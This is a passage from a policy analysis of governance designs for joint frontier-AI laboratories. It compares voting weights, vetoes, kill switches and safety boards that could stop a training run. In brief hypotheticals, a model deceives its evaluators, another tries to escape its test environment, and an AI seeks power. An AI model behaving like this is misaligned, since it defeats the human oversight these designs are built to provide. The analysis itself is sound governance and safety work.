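3. The Scaling and Deployment Board and the Director of Security check that the team is following the safety framework. The Executive Director can dismiss the Director of Security but not the members of the board.
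4. The Scaling and Deployment Board advises the managers and the Member Representative Board on whether to scale up.
5. If the decision is significant, the Member Representative Board votes. Major decisions require a supermajority, so a large enough minority can stop the run.

The expert Scaling and Deployment Board may have more power than its advisory role suggests. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the Member Representative Board would approve significant scaling decisions "proposed by" the experts. If only the experts can put such a proposal to a vote, they can stop a run by declining to propose it. But elsewhere in the plan they only make recommendations, and nothing prevents the Member Representative Board from ignoring them.

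Joint responsibility for the safety framework could also give the experts some power. A framework that prohibited training above a certain capability level without specified safeguards might let them halt a training run. But Petropoulos and colleagues mostly describe standards for security and deployment, and they don't say what happens if the experts find a violation and the Executive Director disagrees.

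The members have the most control before a large run begins, because it can't go ahead without their approval. But their approval is required only if someone classifies the run as significant. The plan doesn't say how large a run must be to count as significant or who decides, so a manager could split one large increase into several smaller ones without asking the members to approve them.

Control is weaker once training has started. Suppose tests five weeks into a ten-week run suggest that the model is deceiving its evaluators. The Scaling and Deployment Board recommends stopping, but the Executive Director refuses. The managers report to the Member Representative Board only once a quarter, so the run could finish before the next report. Petropoulos and colleagues also want public safety assessments, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of what models in training can do, which might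 alert governments sooner.

Governments that learned of the danger could replace the Executive Director, but if this counted as a major decision, it would need a supermajority, and a minority that supported the run could block it. The plan has no emergency vote for pausing a run. Member countries would therefore control who leads the laboratory and which large projects start, but they might not be able to use that control fast enough in an emergency.

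### Weights and thresholds

Votes on the Member Representative Board would be partly weighted by investment. Petropoulos and colleagues don't say how large the weighted part would be or what share of votes a supermajority would need, and both could change the outcome of a vote.

If every eligible founder joined, the board would have 33 member countries. Suppose the four largest contributors provide 60 percent of the members' money and major decisions need two-thirds of the votes.

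| How votes are divided | The four largest | The other 29 | Result when the two groups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by investment | 60.0% | 40.0% | Neither group can pass a decision |
| Half equally, half by investment | 36.1% | 63.9% | Neither group can pass a decision |
| All equally | 12.1% | 87.9% | The 29 can pass a decision |

In this example, the four largest contributors gain a joint veto once investment determines more than about 44 percent of the votes. Changing that share by a few percentage points could affect whether the four can jointly stop a training run.

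Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that strategic decisions, such as admitting new countries, should require a supermajority of the full members and a supermajority of the founders. They leave the threshold to later negotiations among the founders. The rule might make no difference at first, because every full member would also be a founder. As others joined and diluted the founders' share of the total vote, the founders could still use the rule to protect the original mission.

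The European Commission's role is less clear. Its representative would break ties, but this could matter only for ordinary decisions, since an evenly split vote already fails when a decision needs a supermajority. Even for ordinary decisions, exact ties would be rare because votes would be weighted.

The Commission could become much more powerful if EU money carried votes. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU funding for InvestAI, a broader investment partnership. If the EU put the same amount into a €35 billion laboratory and votes were allocated only by funding, the Commission would hold 57 percent of the votes. If EU money carried no votes, national governments would control a laboratory that the common budget had largely paid for. Petropoulos and colleagues list the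 EU as a main source of funding but don't address whether its money would carry votes.

### Companies and access to models

Companies would advise the institution but wouldn't vote on how it was run. They could license models, rent spare computing power, or fund individual programs in return for part of the intellectual property. In an earlier article, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggested a shareholder system that would pay dividends to member countries and participating companies. Companies could receive dividends without having votes, but one that supplied a large part of the budget could influence the laboratory by threatening to leave.

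The laboratory would release its models under stricter rules as they became more dangerous. It would begin by publishing the weights. If that became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified companies in exchange for funding. For models with extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and run the models for customers itself.

In both of the first two stages, other people receive the model weights. The plan requires the Member Representative Board to approve significant decisions on release, but it doesn't assign anyone to decide when to move from one stage to the next. If the managers made this decision, they would have a financial reason to keep licensing models as long as possible, since the fees would support their programs.

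The managers would have to devote at least 25 percent of spending on computing and staff to fundamental research, such as studying how models reach their answers. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that without this rule money would drift toward quick commercial results.

### What a Joint Undertaking would mean for votes

The proposed legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU creates to run research with governments and companies. The CFG commissioned The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, to compare several legal models, and it judged this one the best fit. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, sell products and set more flexible employment terms than other EU bodies.

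A Joint Undertaking can also start quickly. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN was instead founded by treaty, and according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, its twelve founding states took almost four and a half years to get from a speech proposing the laboratory to full ratification.

The legal form of a Joint Undertaking doesn't determine how votes are divided. Some Joint Undertakings have boards made up entirely of public bodies, while others include companies or countries outside the EU. Petropoulos and colleagues cite EuroHPC as one of several bodies that use weighted voting for some decisions. The drafters of the founding regulation would still have to choose the weights, the threshold and the Commission's share.

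Britain, Switzerland and Canada have no vote in the EU institutions that would write the regulation and could later amend it. A founders' veto in EU law would therefore protect these countries less than one in a treaty, which nobody could change without the consent the treaty required. They would have to weigh this disadvantage against the years that negotiating a treaty might take.

EuroHPC also shows why the division of powers matters. Petropoulos and colleagues blame its administrative problems on unclear governance and want the regulation to specify whether the board or the Executive Director controls hiring. It would need to be just as clear about who can stop a training run.

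### The bridge-power partnership

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power that can't keep up with the leading developers alone. The 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting. The proposal focuses on frontier AI, meaning models at or near the current state of the art, and doesn't require the partnership to reach AGI.

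They argue that a country that relies on American or Chinese models may lose access to them or have to accept worse terms, and that the provider could copy its sensitive data. But avoiding these models may leave a country behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent.

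They think bridge powers could overcome this disadvantage together. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so partners save a lot by paying for it once. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading computing cluster will cost more than $20 billion. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of these researchers now work for American employers, and the partnership would have to persuade them to move.

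The partnership would have a few core facilities, and members would contribute money, computing power, data or researchers. It would look for better methods instead of trying to match American spending. Its governance would be "agile and streamlined". Member states would oversee appointed leaders, who would run operations independently, and the partnership would avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects.

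These principles rule out very little. They would fit CERN for AI, with its political board and powerful Executive Director. They would also fit a council that approved every large training run by simple majority, or one that approved a yearly budget and left each run to the managers. Governments would have much more power over training if the council approved each run than if it approved only the budget.

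Abecassis and colleagues propose no voting weights, thresholds or vetoes, and they don't list the founding members. They leave those members to decide whether to license the models, publish them, run them centrally or combine these methods, with licensing as the working assumption. They promise responsible development but don't say who could stop work on safety grounds. Two other designs give that power to a safety board or a treaty council.

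A follow-up post, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, repeats the call for agile governance without adding a voting rule. It describes one way to divide control, with countries training models together and then using them independently. This would protect a member from losing access after a political dispute, but it would make a joint safety decision much harder to enforce. If ten countries held working copies of a model and one discovered that the model could help with cyberattacks, that country could withdraw only its own copy. Recalling the rest would require the other nine governments to agree, unless the founding agreement gave someone the power to order it.

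Abecassis and colleagues argue that a multinational project encourages wider access, because members with different interests would find it hard to withhold the technology completely. They present this as an advantage over control by a single state. Those different interests could also make it harder to withhold a dangerous model.

### Why the founders would choose, and what waiting costs

Abecassis and colleagues say they leave these matters open to avoid preempting "the sovereign choices of founding members". This is reasonable at such an early stage. A formula that suited Canada and some European countries might not suit India or South Korea, and publishing one too early could drive away possible founders. Leaving it out also lets governments support the general idea before they know what share of power they would get.

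The drawback is that the hardest bargaining comes later. One founding country might offer a data center, another money and a third fifty leading researchers. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that access and licensing rights could grow with such contributions. To allocate votes the same way, the founders would first have to agree on what each contribution is worth. The more they value chips relative to talent, the more power the first country would have compared with the third.

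Later bargaining may also be less equal. Once a country has built a data center and the researchers have moved there, it can threaten to withhold electricity or access. The other founders would have a stronger position if they settled the votes before construction began. Intelsat's founders also postponed their permanent agreement, but they first adopted interim rules with exact shares and thresholds.

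Delay is particularly expensive for this project. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the opportunity to catch up is closing, and assume that the cost of a leading training run multiplies by 2.4 each year. If the founders took as long to set up the laboratory as CERN's did, the cost would rise about fiftyfold in that time. They might therefore accept a vague agreement just to get started, and the managers would fill in the missing rules through their daily decisions.

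### The dispute over the CERN name

In February 2025, von der Leyen said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since used similar language for its AI Gigafactories, which are large computing centers, and for a collection of research grants. Holger Hoos and Irgens, who lead Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". Hoos is also one of the 29 authors of the bridge-power plan.

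Hoos and Irgens identify six features that made CERN successful. A treaty gives it legitimacy and stability. It is independent of industry, individual countries and bodies such as the Commission, and takes only public money. Each country sends a political and a scientific delegate to its council. Its funding is large and long-term, its facilities are in one place, and its visiting scientists take their knowledge home. They think shared supercomputers and temporary grants are not enough to create such an institution.

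According to Chatham House, each country on CERN's council has two delegates but one vote, and the council decides by simple majority. With the 23 members that Chatham House counts, any twelve can pass an ordinary decision, whatever they contribute to the budget. The CERN Convention sets higher thresholds for some major matters, including two-thirds to appoint the Director-General and unanimity to admit a new member state. Equal votes prevent one rich country from dominating, but governments paying billions of euros for data centers could be reluctant to accept them.

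By these standards, the CFG's plan isn't much like CERN either.

| Feature | CERN | CERN for AI | Bridge-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty | EU Joint Undertaking | Left open |
| National delegates | One political, one scientific | One political | Left open |
| Votes | One per country | Partly by investment | Left open |
| Majority needed | Simple for ordinary decisions, two-thirds or unanimity for some major ones | Weighted supermajority for major decisions | Left open |
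| Funding | Public only | Public and private | Money and contributions in kind |
| Location | Concentrated | Central site and partner institutions | A few core facilities |

Petropoulos and colleagues answer some of these objections. They think a treaty would take too long and a laboratory without private partners would struggle to turn research into products. They still want lasting public commitments and would give companies no vote. But Hoos and Irgens want independence from the Commission, which would be hard to achieve in an institution created by EU law and partly funded from the EU budget.

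There is also a case for the Commission's more gradual approach. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC computing center, told Research Professional News that Europe should make the most of what it already has, including EuroHPC, instead of "reinventing the wheel". This would cost less and avoid a long fight over a new charter, but it would leave participating countries without a common body that could approve or stop the training of a frontier model.

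The label "CERN for AI" covers so many ideas that agreement on it means little. In an author's comment written with an AI model, *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used the name. They included laboratories for building frontier models, safety institutes that only test them and programs for sharing computing power. A government that endorsed a "CERN for AI" might be endorsing an institution with no authority over training.

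In a submission on RAISE, the Commission's project to support AI in science, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argued that good design could turn the project into the research hub of a CERN for AI. In October 2026, the Commission launched a RAISE scheme for companies and foundations to pledge models, computing power and data. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Such pledges could help researchers, but the companies keep control of the models.

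### Doubts about catching up

Chatham House worries that a CERN for AI could prove too expensive or cumbersome, and that large technology companies could capture it. The LessWrong post argues that the politically realistic version is a European laboratory that would stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. If that is right, companies elsewhere would usually have built a dangerous capability before the laboratory's members voted on it. The members' decisions would still matter for the release of weights, because publishing an older model can spread abilities that companies have kept under control.

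In *The Moonshot*, Leicht doubts that middle powers can compete at the frontier as they are now. Leicht points out that even companies with far more experience are struggling, such as xAI, which now rents computing power to Anthropic. Leicht argues that countries seeking real independence must compete using methods already known to work. This challenges the bridge-power plan, which aims to succeed with new methods and less money.

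Abecassis and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the leading models while spending less. They add that their partnership wouldn't need to earn a quick profit, and that its members would value guaranteed access even to a model slightly behind the best. The Logic reports that Bengio still insists middle powers can compete at the frontier if they work together.

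Ben Harack, another of the 29 authors, says in Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* that the partnership's members would keep stronger AI industries even if the collaboration dissolved. That is a good reason to invest, but the founders would also need to agree on who kept the model weights and shared data after a breakup, and whether any safety restrictions would still apply.

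Political support was uneven in 2026. At an event on a middle-power coalition for AI safety, Bengio argued that countries such as Canada could gain a lot from AI but could also be harmed by unsafe systems or economic domination. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that one policy adviser at the event saw little follow-up to Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's call for middle powers to work together.

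The European Future AI Initiative, which seven EU countries launched with the Commission in December, is a more concrete step toward a shared laboratory. It is a nonprofit, according to Libnanews, and Telecompaper puts its initial funding at more than €1 billion. The CFG wanted about thirty times as much over three years. Companies have promised much of the money, which may make it harder to limit them to an advisory role. Because all seven countries are in the EU, they don't yet have to settle what votes Britain, Switzerland or Canada would get.

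## Open Global Investment (2025): shareholders vote and the host government can block

Under Open Global Investment (OGI), companies would build AGI, people and governments worldwide would own the shares, and the host country's government would set the rules. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) calls this "basically the status quo", or at least close to it. He has no strong conviction that OGI is the best plan, and developed it so that people could compare it with more radical ones. He defines AGI as AI general and capable enough to transform the economy, the labor market and national security.

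OGI isn't a joint project in the strict sense, because no group of governments would oversee the company. But foreign governments could buy shares instead of negotiating a charter, and still get what the treaty plans promise them, a share of the profits and some say over AGI. In a 2026 interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, Bostrom gives the example of Chinese investors buying into American AI companies and Americans into Chinese ones, so that each side gains something if the other succeeds.

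### Who decides what

Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp. Friendly governments would help it get far ahead by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors' access to chips. The United States could also waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy those competitors. In another version of OGI, several companies would compete without this help. Bostrom doesn't favor either version. A single company with a large lead could pause to work on safety, while competition usually brings faster progress and lower prices.

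He doesn't list the matters on which shareholders would vote, so the table below assumes ordinary American company law.

| Decision | Shareholders | Board and managers | Host government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or pausing a training run | No direct vote | Decide | Can forbid a run or order a pause |
| Using a model internally | No direct vote | Decide | Can restrict it, if it knows |
| Selling a model | No direct vote | Choose buyers, price and conditions | Can block the sale |
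| Releasing model weights | No direct vote | Decide | Can forbid it |
| Electing directors | Vote | Usually nominate the candidates | Votes only if it owns shares |
| Amending the charter | Vote | Usually propose the change | Can pass laws that override it |

Shareholders influence training and deployment mainly through the directors they elect. A fund that owned 15 percent of AGI Corp and thought a training run was dangerous couldn't put the run to a binding vote. It would have to persuade the board or campaign for new directors, and the run might finish before either effort succeeded.

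The charter could go beyond the rules of a typical large company. Bostrom suggests that the board meet more often and have its own resources for internal oversight. The charter could also require a two-thirds shareholder vote before the company releases model weights, but he proposes no such rule.

AGI Corp might be a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public mission as well as profit. Its directors would then have more freedom to give up revenue for safety. Bostrom adds that foreign governments could sue in American courts if the company neglected its mission. They could also regulate its products at home, or keep it out of their markets until it obeyed local law. Governments with large markets could get concessions this way without owning shares, but a European sales ban wouldn't stop the company from training a model in Texas.

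### The dual veto

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom says OGI has "something of a dual veto structure". Both the company and the host government would have to favor a step for it to go ahead, whereas a government laboratory would need only the government's approval. The company could decline to build a model it considered too risky, and the government could stop a model that failed its standards.

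Under the rules Bostrom describes, the company acts unless the government forbids it, so a training run that the government hasn't noticed goes ahead. Requiring a license for each large run could reverse this default, since the company would have to wait for approval. Bostrom mentions licenses for a different purpose. The United States could shut out competitors by outlawing unlicensed AGI projects and licensing only AGI Corp.

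The company's veto also protects less when there are more companies. Bostrom acknowledges that if five companies are competing and one declines to build a dangerous product, another may build it. The vetoes protect the public only while different people hold them. A government might own a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions or make them alone. Bostrom thinks very soft nationalization could improve oversight, but a government that controlled both the regulator and the board would hold both vetoes.

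The host government is the plan's only outside safety authority. It could halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards. Officials would need a reason to intervene, but once a halt was in force, the company would have to prove that it met the standards. Other governments have no veto.

Bostrom also warns that no government can write rules fast enough if AI improves from human level to superintelligence very quickly. He compares this to a military campaign, which depends on the judgment of commanders in the field. He suggests that executives could meet regularly with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, perhaps including the president, or that the government could place its own representatives inside the company. These officials would learn of a warning sign sooner, but Bostrom doesn't say whether they could order a pause themselves.

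### Broad ownership, narrow control

Suppose AGI Corp has 100 million shares. Its founders own 10 million, ten large investment funds own 20 million between them, and three foreign governments own 5 million each. Millions of small investors around the world own the other 55 million. The table shows how the votes divide under four arrangements.

| Holder | One vote per share, everyone votes | Small investors vote only a fifth of their shares | Founders' shares carry ten votes | Small investors' shares carry no votes |
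|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10.0% | 17.9% | 52.6% | 22.2% |
| Ten funds | 20.0% | 35.7% | 10.5% | 44.4% |
| Three foreign governments | 15.0% | 26.8% | 7.9% | 33.3% |
| Small investors | 55.0% | 19.6% | 28.9% | 0% |

With equal votes and full turnout, small investors have a majority. But few of them follow company elections. If they vote only a fifth of their shares, the founders and the ten funds together have 53.6 percent of the votes cast and can elect the board, though they own less than a third of the company. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street already control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. He compares them to elected representatives, who also make decisions for many other people. But savers who choose a cheap index fund rarely choose it for its managers' views on AI safety.

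Different classes of shares can concentrate control further. When the founders' shares carry ten votes each, the founders have a majority. Bostrom's own illustration includes a class with 1,000 votes per share. A founder holding such shares could outvote everyone else with only a thousandth of all the shares, if the others had one vote per share. He stresses that his numbers are only examples and that votes should ideally be spread widely. Issuing some shares without votes can instead give some foreign investors a larger share of the vote. The three governments have 15 percent of the votes in the first column and a third in the last, without buying any more shares.

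Bostrom would encourage foreign governments and citizens to invest, including those of rival powers, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Three countries at the limit could together own 60 percent of a company based in the United States. The proposal does not guarantee the United States a majority like the 52 percent it would hold in Intelsat for AGI, so it would rely on its power to regulate the company for protection.

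The limit also applies to shares, which may carry different numbers of votes. A country that owned 20 percent of the company in ten-vote shares would have 71 percent of the votes if all other shares carried one. This could happen because Bostrom suggests reserving share classes with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. That would reward cooperation, but it would require a separate limit on votes.

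Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, is a recent real example. It is set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation (The Irish Times, *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). The filing creates five classes of common stock but offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Each public share has one vote. Chief executive Dario Amodei and six other founders will have 50.1 percent of the voting power through a single special share (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Public investors can't take over the board either, because a separate trust elects most of it (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

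Anthropic's listing moves closer to OGI in one respect, by letting many more people share in the profits, but it gives them little control. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Bostrom notes that companies may stay private because they fear activist investors, public disclosure and the loss of founder control, and he suggests multiple share classes to reassure them. But giving founders extra votes so that they are willing to sell shares can leave foreign buyers with almost no say.

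### If the host government takes over

Foreign shareholders could lose influence even without formal nationalization. The United States already reviews foreign investment in defense companies, and it can block a purchase or restrict the investor's votes and access to information. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be especially exposed because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for job losses.

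He would therefore have the host government promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Leaders would repeat these promises regularly and ideally write them into laws and treaties. Wide ownership is also supposed to help, since rich and powerful Americans who own shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure.

The August 2025 version of the paper adds the argument that US law protects foreign shareholders better than treaties protect partner countries. The US Constitution requires the government to follow due process and pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this. Congress can override a treaty with a later law and leave the other countries without a remedy in American courts. Bostrom also recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after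 the Second World War, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense.

Property rights have failed too. Bostrom mentions that the U.S. government canceled gold clauses in contracts during the Great Depression, which the Supreme Court upheld by five votes to four, and that laws allow it to freeze foreign assets in an emergency. Even when the law works, it usually provides money rather than the lost property. In another of his examples, the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s, and a century later the Supreme Court awarded them about $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. A government that bought shares to influence AGI might likewise find that their market value doesn't make up for losing that influence.

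Physical safeguards would protect control more directly. AGI Corp could keep some data centers and model weights abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. Using more sites would make theft harder to prevent, because each would need strong security.

Bostrom also describes a remote kill switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the data centers. The data centers could restart when the messages resumed.

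This switch, like those in Intelsat for AGI, is meant to resist a takeover, but six worried governments could also use it to pause a dangerous training run. That would give them a collective veto that OGI otherwise lacks. After a takeover, though, engineers might be able to remove the switch.

### Bostrom's case against the alternatives

One of the three models Bostrom compares with OGI is a "Manhattan Project", in which the US government would build AGI itself. By his figures, this would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership. Even if all Americans shared the project equally, its ownership would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

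This comparison is more favorable to OGI for profits than for votes. If seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes and the rest are distributed like worldwide stock ownership, the coefficient for votes rises to between 0.95 and 0.96. OGI then has almost no advantage in spreading control, though it still includes people in more countries.

Bostrom's objections to a "CERN for AGI" are mostly practical. It would need huge amounts of public money and an untested organization, and existing AI companies would have little reason to support it. Staff from many countries, some with diplomatic protection, would make it hard to stop spies from stealing models before they were made safe. CERN doesn't face this problem because fundamental physics has few such secrets. Bostrom also doubts that an international laboratory could move as fast as a company. The laboratory wouldn't end the race by itself,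 since countries and companies could keep building their own systems unless a binding agreement stopped them.

Bostrom considers Intelsat more similar to OGI than CERN is, because Intelsat was partly commercial. He objects that an AGI version would take longer to set up than a company and would need much of its funding from governments. AI companies might also prefer running their own projects to working as contractors. Most importantly, governments would own the project, so business leaders and politicians would have no personal stake in defending it against seizure.

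MacAskill's 2026 plan partly addresses this last objection by letting companies and individuals buy non-voting equity in Intelsat for AGI. But governments would still have to agree on a charter first, whereas an OGI company can start under existing law and add treaties later.

Bostrom concedes that the treaty models have some advantages. A partnership of governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and its members might avoid American taxes on their profits. China might also be more willing to close its own projects in favor of an intergovernmental one. But he argues that the United States and China are far from such a bargain, and that if conditions changed enough to make it possible, a similar deal around a company might be possible too.

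Forethought argues for government leadership without discussing OGI by name. It says corporate governance was neither designed nor tested to control political power. A chief executive whose company built AGI might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore them. Forethought also expects the host government to step in hastily, and without other countries, before a private company became that powerful. If so, OGI's shareholders would end up in the national project that Bostrom wants to avoid, and his legal and physical protections would have to work during the emergency that prompted the government to act.

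### Readers' objections

Several readers objected to the people the plan would reward. One had turned down an offer to invest in Anthropic's first funding round for fear that the company would increase the risk of catastrophe, and thought OGI would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Another would support the plan only if existing owners' shares were heavily diluted or redistributed. Bostrom answers that there is a presumption against confiscating these people's gains afterward because they invested under the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes, but not rates near 100 percent. His example, an extra 10 percent tax on incomes above $1 trillion, would reduce the founders' wealth without changing their votes.

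Richer people could also buy more votes. One critic called the ability to buy shares an arbitrary way to choose who controls such a powerful technology. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence each, but argues that they would probably have even less under a national project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares on their behalf. His argument is reasonable against those two alternatives, but less convincing against a treaty that reserves votes for poorer countries, which he thinks the powerful would be unlikely to accept.

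Insiders could also train a superintelligence to favor themselves over the other shareholders. Bostrom says officials and heads of nonprofits abuse their positions too, so critics need to show that the problem is worse in companies. He suggests the answer may depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge.

Others doubted the promises to investors. One reader thought President Trump had made it impossible for the United States to guarantee anything to foreign governments. Bostrom called this an overstatement, since demand for American assets continued and yields on 30-year Treasury bonds were fairly modest. Those yields are evidence that investors expect to be repaid, but they are little evidence of whether Washington would let foreigners vote on a strategic technology. Another reader noted that Chinese law protects investors less well. Bostrom replied that this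 makes a Chinese version less likely but doesn't make it less desirable.

Readers also asked what OGI would do about an AI that tried to seize power. Bostrom said every governance model has this problem, and that OGI has two points at which someone could stop a dangerous system. One reader disagreed, arguing that an international agreement to halt development before superintelligence would address the danger directly. Bostrom accepts that OGI is the wrong plan for anyone who wants to stop AGI completely, though he thinks people are more likely to align AI than to shut it down.

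Bostrom intends OGI only for the period before superintelligence, after which leaders might have superintelligent advisers to help them design something better. But shares don't expire, and OGI has no deadline for new arrangements and no rule for making shareholders give up their votes. One critic feared that the owners of the most powerful company in history could block any replacement. MacAskill's draft treaty does set a deadline for new arrangements.

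## Two designs that say who may stop the work: a project safety board and a treaty council

Two documents from 2025 include powers to stop AI development that most plans for a joint laboratory lack, although neither proposes such a laboratory. One describes safety features for an AGI project run by the US government alone. The other is a draft international agreement to prevent superintelligence that would forbid most of the training a joint project would do. Both are useful because the expert boards in CERN for AI mostly advise, and MacAskill's draft treaty has no safety body.

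### The safety board

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make centralization less dangerous if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The paper takes no position on whether centralization is likely or wise. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.

A civilian-led board of technical experts would have to approve the most dangerous steps. An act of Congress would give it the power to permit or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power, or using a trained model for specified kinds of research inside the project. Board members could demand reports from the technical teams and would have the same access to data centers, staff and information as contractors working on site.

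The act of Congress matters because experts on earlier government projects often lacked binding powers. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they weren't members and the committee could ignore them. Today, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse finds a closer model in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners make binding rules for reactors.

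As with the same two nuclear bodies, the president could nominate members and the Senate could confirm them. On the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, no political party may hold more than three of the five seats. Finding qualified people would be harder than in nuclear safety, because there is less agreement on what counts as expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and suggests recruiting from independent safety research organizations and from people who test defense technology. Even qualified candidates disagree widely about the danger, so a president could strongly influence the board's decisions by choosing whom to nominate.

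As far as possible, the board would judge only technical safety. It could order a halt, but it couldn't decide whether to tell China or begin treaty talks. A separate division would plan for those situations. The limit is meant to keep a few experts from gaining too much power, but Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no clear line between safety and strategy. Board members who think China is catching up may accept more risk without noticing. The proposal also doesn't specify who decides whether a disputed question is technical, so the government could try to keep an awkward case away from the board by calling it strategic.

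### The checkpoints

A single model would have to pass several checkpoints.

- Before pre-training, the main stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large dataset.
- After pre-training and before post-training, when developers improve the model's skills and adjust its behavior.
- Before the project uses the model internally. The board could approve some uses and refuse others.
- Before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

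At each one, the technical teams would present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve continuing. If the teams can't make the case, the model goes no further, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

The board would set the level of risk it would accept. Nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that a large meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. A separate team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so the board wouldn't depend entirely on figures from people who wanted its approval.

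Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the board's size or the supermajority. If the board had five members like the nuclear bodies, two-thirds and three-quarters would both mean four votes, and any two members could stop a model. The party limit would keep the president's party to three seats, too few to approve a step alone. But if the threshold counted only sitting members and the other two seats were vacant, those three members could approve everything.

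This is close to MAGIC's rule that development stops when researchers can't prove safety, except that this design assigns someone to judge the proof. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the rule would probably cause pauses, since nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

The checkpoints cover internal use, which several plans for a joint project leave unclear. They don't cover release to outside users or publication of the model weights, though Hastings-Woodhouse presents the list as examples and the board could add to it. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are less risky and easier to reverse, such as changing what the technical teams must report. That threshold may be too low for relaxing the reporting rules, because the board depends on those reports to learn that something has gone wrong.

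### From an employee's halt to the board's decision

A junior engineer who notices that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment may stop the run without a manager's permission.

1. The engineer contacts a designated colleague, who carries out the halt. Senior staff take turns in this job, and whoever holds it stays away from the model so that the model can't manipulate them.
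2. Within an hour, the engineer explains the reasons in a report to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams.
3. If the threat seems credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause or resume training. Before training can resume, the technical teams have to present a safety case and win a supermajority.

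The times only illustrate the principle that a longer pause needs more senior approval. At first, the engineer who wants the run to stay stopped has to persuade the compliance and risk teams that the danger is real. Once the decision reaches the board, those who want to continue have to make the case, and two worried members of a five-member board could keep the run stopped.

It's unclear which pauses must go to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to settle problems at a lower level where they can, but also lists resuming training after a pause as a decision that needs a supermajority. Taken literally, this would require a board vote after every false alarm. Congress could avoid this by requiring the board's approval to restart a run only if the pause had lasted longer than a set time, perhaps a day.

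Other industries already give junior staff this kind of authority. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops it. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew to challenge their superiors. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system for sending critical intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

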